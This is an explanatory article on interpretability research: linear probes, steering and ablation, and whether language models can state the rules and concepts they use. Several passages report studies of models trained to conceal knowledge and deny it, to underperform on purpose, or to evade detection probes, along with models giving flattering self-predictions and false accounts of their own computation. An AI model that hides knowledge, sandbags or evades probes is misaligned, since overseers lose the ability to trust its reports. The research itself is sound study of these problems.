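# Recovering implicit concepts from the internal representations of neural networks

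## What it means for a network to use a concept it cannot state

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers in those steps, example after example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In the process, the network learns to detect properties of the input that nobody chose in advance, and training produces no list of them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover these properties from the network's internal computations.

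Here, a concept is any property of the input or situation that the network's computation can distinguish, whether or not people have a word for it. An implicit concept affects what the network does, but the network does not or cannot state it. Asking the network is therefore a poor way to find such concepts, and impossible with a chess program that has no language output. A language model generates statements about itself by the same kind of computation as the rest of its text, and those statements may have little to do with what caused its behaviour.

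### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and passes new ones to the next layer. An activation is the list computed at one layer for one position in the input. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, or an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point, so activations have lengths and angles between them, and they can be added and subtracted. Each activation has 768 numbers in the small image model discussed below and thousands in large language models.

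Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, explains that at the first layer the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the model's prediction of the next token. The model makes its inferences about the text in the layers between these two.

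### A concept as a direction

In a toy example, a network's activation for each sentence is only two numbers, and the concept of interest is whether the sentence is in Spanish. We run three Spanish sentences and three in other languages through the network and record each activation.

| Sentence | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish 1 | (4, 3) | 5.0 |
| Spanish 2 | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| Spanish 3 | (5, 6) | 7.6 |
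| Other 1 | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Other 2 | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| Other 3 | (1, 2) | 2.0 |

The Spanish activations have the mean (5, 4) and the others have the mean (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by this length gives the concept direction r = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and points from the "other" group towards the Spanish group. We score an activation by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers of r and adding the products. The two means score 6.4 and 1.4, so a natural cut-off is 3.9, halfway between them. A new sentence with activation (3, 4) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, which is above the cut-off, so the rule classes it as Spanish. A small classifier like this, which predicts a concept from activations, is called a probe.

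A real activation has components along thousands of such directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose representation might lie far along a network's directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak".

A score measures where an activation lies. To learn whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activation partway through the computation and run the remaining layers. There are three standard ways to make this change.

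Steering changes x to x + αr, where r is the direction and α sets the strength. With α = 5, the third non-Spanish sentence moves from (1, 2) to (5, 5), and its score rises from 2.0 to 7.0, well inside the Spanish range. If the network uses the concept, it should now treat the sentence as Spanish.

Ablation removes the direction by replacing x with x − (x·r)r, where x·r is the score. The new sentence moves from (3, 4) to (−0.84, 1.12) and scores exactly zero. A typical non-Spanish sentence scores 1.4, so ablation can push an activation to a place where no ordinary input would put it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method, a difference of means followed by addition or projection, on the direction that leads a model to decline a request.

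A swap needs a second direction, so let French have the direction (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to r. The new sentence scores 4.8 for Spanish and 1.4 for French, and exchanging the two scores moves it to (−1.76, 4.68). In a network with thousands of dimensions, everything outside the plane of these two directions stays the same, so the swap is a fairly precise edit. If the directions are not at right angles, one has to solve for both amounts together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8, but after the "spider" direction is swapped for the "ant" direction it answers 6, although neither animal's name appears in the question or the answer.

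### How far the picture of directions holds

All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues wrote that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The idea has older roots. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "man" to "woman" in a language model's word vectors is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Later tests showed that such regularities are inconsistent. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies on early tests but under 30% on a larger one.

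The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false. Language models, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is surely true, but Lee and colleagues complain that nothing could refute it, because any failure can be explained by saying that the concept isn't one of those that are directions. They propose testing the claim for one concept at a time, in one named model, at one layer, on one set of inputs.

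Whether a probe recovers what a network represents can depend on which concepts the researchers choose to test. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of Othello games and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes for "black" and "white" discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The activations encoded the board in terms that the researchers had not first thought of.

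A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but the model seems to distinguish far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores the extra concepts in overlapping directions, which works because few concepts are present at any one time. For example, suppose a two-dimensional space represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. An input with only concept A, at strength 1, scores 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative scores recovers the right answer. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation looks like that of an input with none of them. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, but they do not disappear.

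Superposition makes the search harder in two ways. First, individual neurons, whose outputs are the single numbers in an activation, tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. This is why Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hold that it is difficult to extract a model's concepts by studying its neurons. Second, a direction computed from examples can also capture whatever else co-occurs with the concept in the data, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns. If the three Spanish sentences had all been recipes, the difference vector would have been partly a direction for food.

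### Encoded, used, reportable

Saying that a network "has" a concept can mean that the concept is encoded, used or reportable. A concept is encoded if someone can read it from the activations. In the linear case, this means that a simple formula fitted to the activations predicts the concept with an error below a set tolerance. A concept is used if changing it in the activations changes what the network does. It is reportable if the model can name it when asked. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that researchers have often slid from claiming that a concept is encoded to claiming that the network uses it.

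Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image network to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. They then fitted probes to the activations at the shapes' positions, and also copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, the probes read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but copying these activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly, but copying a single shape's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The network probably gathers the count at a separate summary position and no longer uses the shapes' positions by the final layers, even though the count can still be read there. This is one small network on artificial images, but one clear case is enough to show that a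 network can encode a concept without using it. The middle-layer results also show that a weak probe does not prove a concept irrelevant.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) gives the best example of a concept that a network uses but cannot report. The researchers trained a language model with 32 billion parameters to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, for instance between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had five randomly drawn weights, one per attribute, which the training text never stated. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights. Partway through training, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true ones, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training,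 these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The preferences seem to have moved to a different place in the network. In models built on the early stage, the layers' importance for choosing peaks at layer 49 of 64, while their importance for reporting peaks at layer 38. In models built on the later stage, both peak at layer 38. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference stored too deep in the network comes too late for the machinery that puts things into words. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain how a model can act on something it cannot state.

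A model's report can also be correct without being based on the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that may call itself a transformer because it learned the phrase from its training data.

When a probe is more accurate than a model's own answers, knowledge the model fails to express may explain only part of the gap. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, asked four language models whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance matters. Linear probes on the same models' activations beat the models' yes-or-no answers in all twelve comparisons; on governance, one model scored 76% by answering and 86% by probe. But the probes had learned from labelled sentences, and a plain classifier over words and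 word pairs, trained on the same kind of labels without access to any activations, also beat all four models' answers on the social and governance sentences. Part of the gap therefore exists because the probes learned how the human annotators applied the categories.

A network can use a representation of a concept for one task and not for another, so a claim that it uses the representation should name the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an example in Claude. When researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its "Spanish" direction for "French", it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The swap changed only the J-space, the part of the activation that the model can put into words, so writing Spanish evidently draws on something else. Even when removing a component has no measurable effect,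 the network may normally use it, because later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss, as Hu and colleagues point out.

### Three ways of not stating a concept

Some networks do not produce language. The chess engine AlphaZero outputs moves and evaluations, and the counting network outputs a number from one to ten. Neither can state a concept whether or not it uses one, so the lack of a statement is no evidence about which concepts it uses.

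A model that can produce language may still fail to explain a concept it uses, as the washing-machine model does at its early stage. Grammar is a more everyday example. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and one can also ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Song and colleagues in which models' answers tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

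In other cases, the model could name the concept but does not. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model deliberately trained to behave this way. Its training data combined 500 questions whose answers fit a user of one gender with examples in which the model denies knowing the user's gender. The trained model gives advice suited to a woman, for example, but when asked, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

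Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for another. Finding that a chess engine represents concepts that grandmasters lack does not show whether a language model can explain its own choices. Similarly, when a model trained to deny a fact does so, this does not show that ordinary models hide information or that they cannot introspect.

A model's outputs often cannot show which condition holds, and examining its internal representations resolves only part of the question. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) compared models that conceal an answer with models from which developers had erased it. Both give the same wrong output to a multiple-choice question. A probe reading the activations identified the correct option 85% of the time in a model trained to underperform, against about 30% for questions the model had never been able to answer. Erasure lowered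 the figure to that same level. The probe can therefore distinguish a model that conceals an answer from one that lacks it, although a model trained specifically to evade the probe can defeat it. The probe would not distinguish a model that withholds a concept from one that cannot express the concept in its explanations, because the concept is detectable in both.

Asked whether a user's request could cause harm, a language model will usually give a sensible yes or no, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, could turn the "no" into a "yes" by steering along a direction for harmfulness. The verdict is encoded, used and reportable, but the criteria behind it may not be. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) separates three criteria, building on distinctions in moderation guidelines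 such as OpenAI's: offensive wording, harmful intent, and practical help towards doing harm. A villain's threat in a novel might meet only the first criterion, and a politely phrased question about making a poison only the third, yet both could be labelled "unsafe". A model's written reasons do not always show how it reached its verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, judging other models' answers, sometimes noted a safety violation under another heading and still marked the answer safe. The criteria and thresholds that such verdicts follow in practice are the model's implicit standard, and even a successful intervention may leave it ambiguous. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a component that shifts a model's moral verdicts could be responding to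 moral content, to normative judgement of any kind, or merely to the word "morally" in the prompt.

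## Whether language models can state the rules they follow

To test whether a model can report a concept it uses, researchers can teach it a rule they already know, check that it follows the rule, and then ask it to state the rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built a dataset for this purpose, ArticulateRules, in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* They finished most of the work by June 2023, so their results on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 are dated, but the design shows the problem clearly.

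### Rules taught by example

Each input in ArticulateRules is a string of five lower-case words or digits, which a hidden rule labels True or False. There are 29 kinds of rule, such as that the string contains the word "lizard" or that it starts with that word. The model reads a few dozen labelled strings and labels a new one. Because ordinary strings often fit several rules at once, Sherburn and colleagues added 15 kinds of altered string, including ones with misspellings, synonyms or capital letters. For example, if the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", only a string containing "DOG" shows whether capitals matter.

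To test articulation, they showed the model the same sort of examples and asked it either to choose between two stated rules or to write the rule in its own words. A written answer counted as correct if it meant the same as the intended rule, or if it differed but still matched the model's labels on a wide range of inputs. The table gives each model's average on the three kinds of rule for which it classified inputs best.

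| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling ordinary strings | 99% | 100% |
| Labelling altered strings | 90% | 93% |
| Choosing between two stated rules | 45% | 100% |
| Stating the rule in its own words | 7% | 72% |

GPT-4 therefore failed to state the rule in 28% of attempts on the kinds of rule where its labels were most accurate. This figure does not cover the other 26 kinds.

GPT-3 did much worse, and further training hardly helped. The researchers finetuned it (trained it further on a small, specific dataset) until it labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten kinds of rule. It then failed to state the rule correctly in any of 200 cases. Next they finetuned it on correct statements of nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. It scored 0% on seven of them, and above 15% on only one. Its wrong answers often included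 the right word but misstated how the rule used it. For a rule about strings that start with "oh", it wrote that the input contained "oh" and "less" in alphabetical order.

Perhaps GPT-3 could not state the rules because it had learned slightly different ones, messy approximations with no short, correct statement. When the researchers left strings with added formatting marks out of the training, accuracy on such strings passed 90% for only three of the ten rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 also could not state the rule "starts with the word W" before it had seen correct statements of other rules, even though its accuracy on that rule stayed at 100% on each of the three kinds of alteration the researchers withheld in turn.

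### The gap in newer models

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes 20 tasks in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw labelled points on a plane, predicted the labels of new points and explained the rule it was using. In six tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule fitted the data. In four, the predictions largely fitted but the stated rule implied a different boundary. In the other ten, neither fitted. Only the four are clear evidence of a gap between the rule the model used and the rule it stated. The stated rules were compared with the data, so in the ten failures the model might have correctly described the bad rule it was using. The model may not have been using a rule about boundaries at all, since copying the label of the nearest example point gives the same answer as the model on 91% of test points.

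In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), GPT-4 inferred a rule from sets of labelled objects, stated it and then labelled new objects. According to the news site The Debrief, 96.3% of its labels agreed with its stated rule on the simpler logical tasks, although it recovered the exact true rule only 44.1% of the time. This agreement does not show that GPT-4 can state a rule it follows implicitly, because it had already written the rule down and could read and apply it when labelling the new objects.

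*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments in which asking models about their rules did not reveal what they had learned. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer without writing out any reasoning, then asked about the rules in a separate conversation. In one invented board game, a piece can capture only from certain squares, which form a checkerboard pattern. Both models learned to choose good moves, but neither learned to state the rules, and they made up false reasons for their moves. In another task, which required adding two numbers from a table, the models stated the rule correctly a fair amount of the time, but they had guessed it about as often before any training, so their correct answers are not evidence of self-knowledge. The models learned these tasks very narrowly, which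 may have made the rules harder to state, and larger models might do better.

A model that succeeds at a task without correctly explaining how may be copying from examples rather than following an unstated rule. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, had six models play a text adventure in which, for some tasks, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. The models read accounts of earlier fights, faced new guardians, and separately described the rule. The correlation between success, adjusted for the number of attempts, and the quality of the stated rule was 0.54 for the models and 0.85 for human players. Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, succeeded fairly often while stating almost no rules correctly. In one kind of task, however, the success rates of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B tracked the odds of picking the right weapon at random from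 those in the accounts, so these two models were probably copying.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All these tests infer what a model does from its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic instead examined the activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They extracted features, which are components of the activations that respond to recognisable properties of the input, and mapped which features influence which others.

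The map has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. In this path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, and this entry activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

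When the researchers asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but neither path in the map carries a 1. The researchers mapped the computation again for this longer conversation and found the same features. Claude was right that it combined 6 and 9, but wrong about where the 9 in 95 came from.

An intervention supports the part of the map that deals with last digits. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active when the model fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can get this year by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to add.

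The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the paths that do the adding developed because they produced correct digits. Nothing in this process would make the explanation match the paths.

### Dispositions that models can describe

Models can sometimes describe tendencies they learned in training. In "Tell me about yourself" (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned models on examples that showed a tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk, but never named it. In "Self-Interpretability" (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues write that the models could then report the tendency with significant accuracy, with no hint of it in the prompt. They add that training a model to take risks may simply also train it to call itself a risk-taker.

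The follow-up study *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes this simpler account more plausible. A rank-1 adapter, about the smallest standard form of finetuning, was enough to produce the self-descriptions, and adding a single steering vector to the activations recovered the full behavioural effect. A vector representing risk-taking could shift a model's choices and its self-descriptions in the same direction without any introspection. The effect was specific to each domain, so there seems to be no general "self-awareness" vector.

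Plunkett and colleagues asked models for much more detail. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents. Each agent chooses the option with the larger total w₁a₁ + … + w₅a₅, where a₁ to a₅ are the option's scores on five attributes and w₁ to w₅ are the agent's hidden random weights, between −100 and 100. Atkinson and colleagues' washing-machine experiment follows the same design.

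The researchers estimated weights from the models' new choices, and these correlated with the true weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported weights that correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, without the finetuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about such choices does not explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports of preferences that the finetuning had not instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o.

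Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, report a much more negative result with 12 models and model variants, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user objects, and asked the model to predict these rates. Across nine such evaluations, predictions from a general description of the situation correlated with behaviour at 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated even better with the target model's behaviour, at 0.35. Asking models about themselves mainly made their predictions more flattering, with rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general.

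I see no contradiction between the two studies, because they asked models about different things. Plunkett and colleagues asked about one kind of choice at a time, and the weights were chosen at random, so no general theory of AI assistants could predict them. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, and they suggest that the network may never represent such a rate in any single run. They also finetuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved the predictions only narrowly, and it changed the behaviour too, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

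### What would count as introspection

An accurate report does not show how the model produced it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, hold that introspection in the strong sense requires two things. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that one could not work out from the input alone. Second, the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

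Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models read short descriptions of right and wrong actions. The experimenters labelled each description by where its activation fell along a direction in the model's activation space. The model then learned from examples to predict these labels, which looked like self-monitoring. But when the direction was one along which the model's activations vary most, simple classifiers matched or beat the model using only the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them. Singh and colleagues also tried an arbitrary direction, which they got by training a probe on shuffled labels. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

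This invalidates the original inference, but it does not show that models lack access to their own states. Two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples even for a system that can read its own activations. Singh and colleagues claim only that the earlier results do not require privileged access.

The condition also needs a limit on what the outside observer can do. A network computes its activations from its input, so an observer with the input, the weights and enough computing power could recover all of them, and no report would meet the condition. The reports in *Self-Interpretability* meet it if the observer sees only a single prompt, because the preferences are random, but not if the observer can collect thousands of the model's choices, which is how the experimenters measured the preferences. Claude's account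 of its addition fails for almost any observer, because a person who knows school arithmetic could have written it from the question. Even GPT-4's correct answers on ArticulateRules fail, because the labelled examples were in the prompt and a careful reader could have found the rule there.

The second condition is harder to test. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually long might be right nearly every time without representing its own states as such. The same problem affects experiments in which researchers inject a concept and ask the model whether it notices. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for this condition. It matters less for finding implicit concepts, since a report would be useful if it were accurate and changed whenever the concept changed, even if the mechanism behind it were simple.

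### What a wrong explanation leaves open

A wrong explanation shows that a model did not use the rule it stated, but does not identify the concept it did use. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model which seems to look for "lizard" might accept either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk", and no ordinary test string would reveal the difference. In the addition case, carrying the 1 and combining two estimates both give 95, so anyone who saw only the answer and the explanation would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

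A model that answers wrongly about a concept may still represent it internally. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B identified all three labels for the capabilities a query calls for in 94% of cases, while the model's own answers got all three right in 68%. Much of what the model failed to state was therefore available in its activations. As in Hazenoot and colleagues' comparison, though, the probes had learned the labelling scheme in training, while the model was given only four examples of it.

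## Probes, and whether the network uses what they find

Part of a probe's accuracy may come from its own training, and the network may not use what the probe reads. Researchers have separate checks for these two problems, but most of the checks can mislead too.

### Fitting a probe

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes back to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks to predict what the images showed. The procedure has changed little since. As in the Spanish example, researchers start with labelled inputs, such as newspaper headlines marked by whether they ran on the front page. They record each input's activation at one layer and one position, fit a classifier to some of these activations and test it on the rest.

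Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this for 113 yes-or-no tasks. They recorded activations at the last token, because by then the model has read the whole text. They fitted each probe on up to 1,024 examples, chose its settings by its performance on held-out examples, and tested it on at least 100 others. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 worked best. Hazenoot and colleagues also tried averaging each activation over all tokens or taking its largest value. They fitted a probe at nearly every layer and trained a second classifier to combine the probes' scores.

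The usual classifier is logistic regression, which gives the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the examples, where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The sum is large when the probe gives the right labels low probabilities. Most researchers add a penalty for large weights so that the probe fits less of the noise. With w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −3.9 from the earlier Spanish example, the new sentence at (3, 4) has w·x + b = 0.9, which gives it a 0.71 probability of being Spanish.

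A difference of means is simpler to compute, but it can give a worse classifier. Suppose a network's activations are (2, 4) and (2, −2) on two inputs with the concept, and (0, 2) and (0, −4) on two without it. The group means are (2, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference is (2, 2), and scoring along it is equivalent to adding the two numbers. The inputs with the concept score 6 and 0, and the others score 2 and −4. A cut-off of 1, halfway between the means, misclassifies two of the four. Logistic regression would learn to use only the first number, which separates the groups perfectly. The difference of means also uses the second number, which varies a lot for other reasons and happened to be higher, on average, when the concept was present.

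Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so many papers report the AUC instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it. In the example, the difference of means ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method from Li and colleagues for making a model's answers more truthful, uses logistic probes to choose which parts of the network to edit, and the difference of means as a direction for editing them.

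### What the probe learned by itself

If an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, including tasks the network has not learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability with a control task. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predicted which of 45 parts of speech each word was. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

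| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is itself a small neural network, and it can learn random tags nearly as well as real ones. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are therefore almost no evidence about ELMo.

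Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier researchers had read such gaps as evidence that the first layer represents grammar better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

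A control task guards only against the shortcut it was built for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

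One objection to judging probes by selectivity is that an expressive probe may learn the control task whatever activations it gets, and still reveal something about the network on the real task. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it would be the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt that the network has the concept, but it doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

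*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both how accurate a probe becomes and how much effort it needs to get there. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

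One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on what Bob has received, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, probe trained on the earlier blocks).

Encoding eight yes-or-no labels takes 8 bits without a probe. With probes, the first two labels still take 2 bits. If a probe trained on those two gives probability 0.8 to the correct value of each of the next two labels, they take 0.64 bits together. If the retrained probe gives 0.95 to the correct value of each of the last four, they take 0.30 bits together, for a total of 2.94 bits. When the labels follow no pattern in the activations, the early probes are no better than guessing, and this method saves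 few bits.

A standard probe on ELMo's initial word vectors, which carry no context, was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real grammatical tags (93.7%). But sending the random tags by the block method took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while their description length was never shorter. Description length is therefore a better measure of how plainly an activation encodes a concept, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

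### Correlates, and what happens when the data shift

Labels cannot distinguish a concept from something that always accompanies it in the training data. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail on simple negations of the same statements, which a probe that had found truth should have handled. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a more extreme case, in which the true answer and the answer the prompt prescribes are the same in every training example, so no amount of such data can show which one the probe detects. The probe fails where the two differ, although another probe, trained on mixed examples, recovers the truth perfectly from the same activations.

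Leaving a category out of the labels causes a related error. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classify statements that are neither. Similarly, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming.

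A good way to check whether a probe has learned a correlate is to test it on data where the correlate no longer accompanies the concept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes for five types of truth also worked on one another's data, but they missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, meaning it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one. The model therefore seems to have a direction for truth that works across these cases, and narrow training data had led the earlier probes to other directions.

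*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), by contrast, concludes that each task has its own truth direction, roughly at right angles to the others. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* notes that probes trained on two tasks can point in very different directions even when a third direction would work for both. Poor transfer between two probes is therefore weak evidence that the model has no common representation of truth.

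When a probe fails on new data, the problem may be in the probe or in the network. Training a new probe on that data can show which. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this with over 2,000 probes on ten models. They added typos to true and false statements, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. On one set of simple facts, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUCs of at least 0.96. Even the retrained probes did worse as the statements became less like ordinary text, so the network's own representation had gotten worse. This also happened with questions that the model answers correctly in their normal wording.

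*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found the opposite for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes did poorly on new tasks, especially those with long answers, but fresh probes trained on each task did well, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently. Both findings can be right, because garbled text may prevent a model from computing whether a statement is true, while a change of task may only change the direction that encodes the result.

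Probes have had mixed results in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Tsatsos, however, trained probes on four base models and could reuse them unchanged on versions that developers had trained further. A probe's accuracy should therefore be reported with a description of the data it came from, since accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

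### Removing a concept

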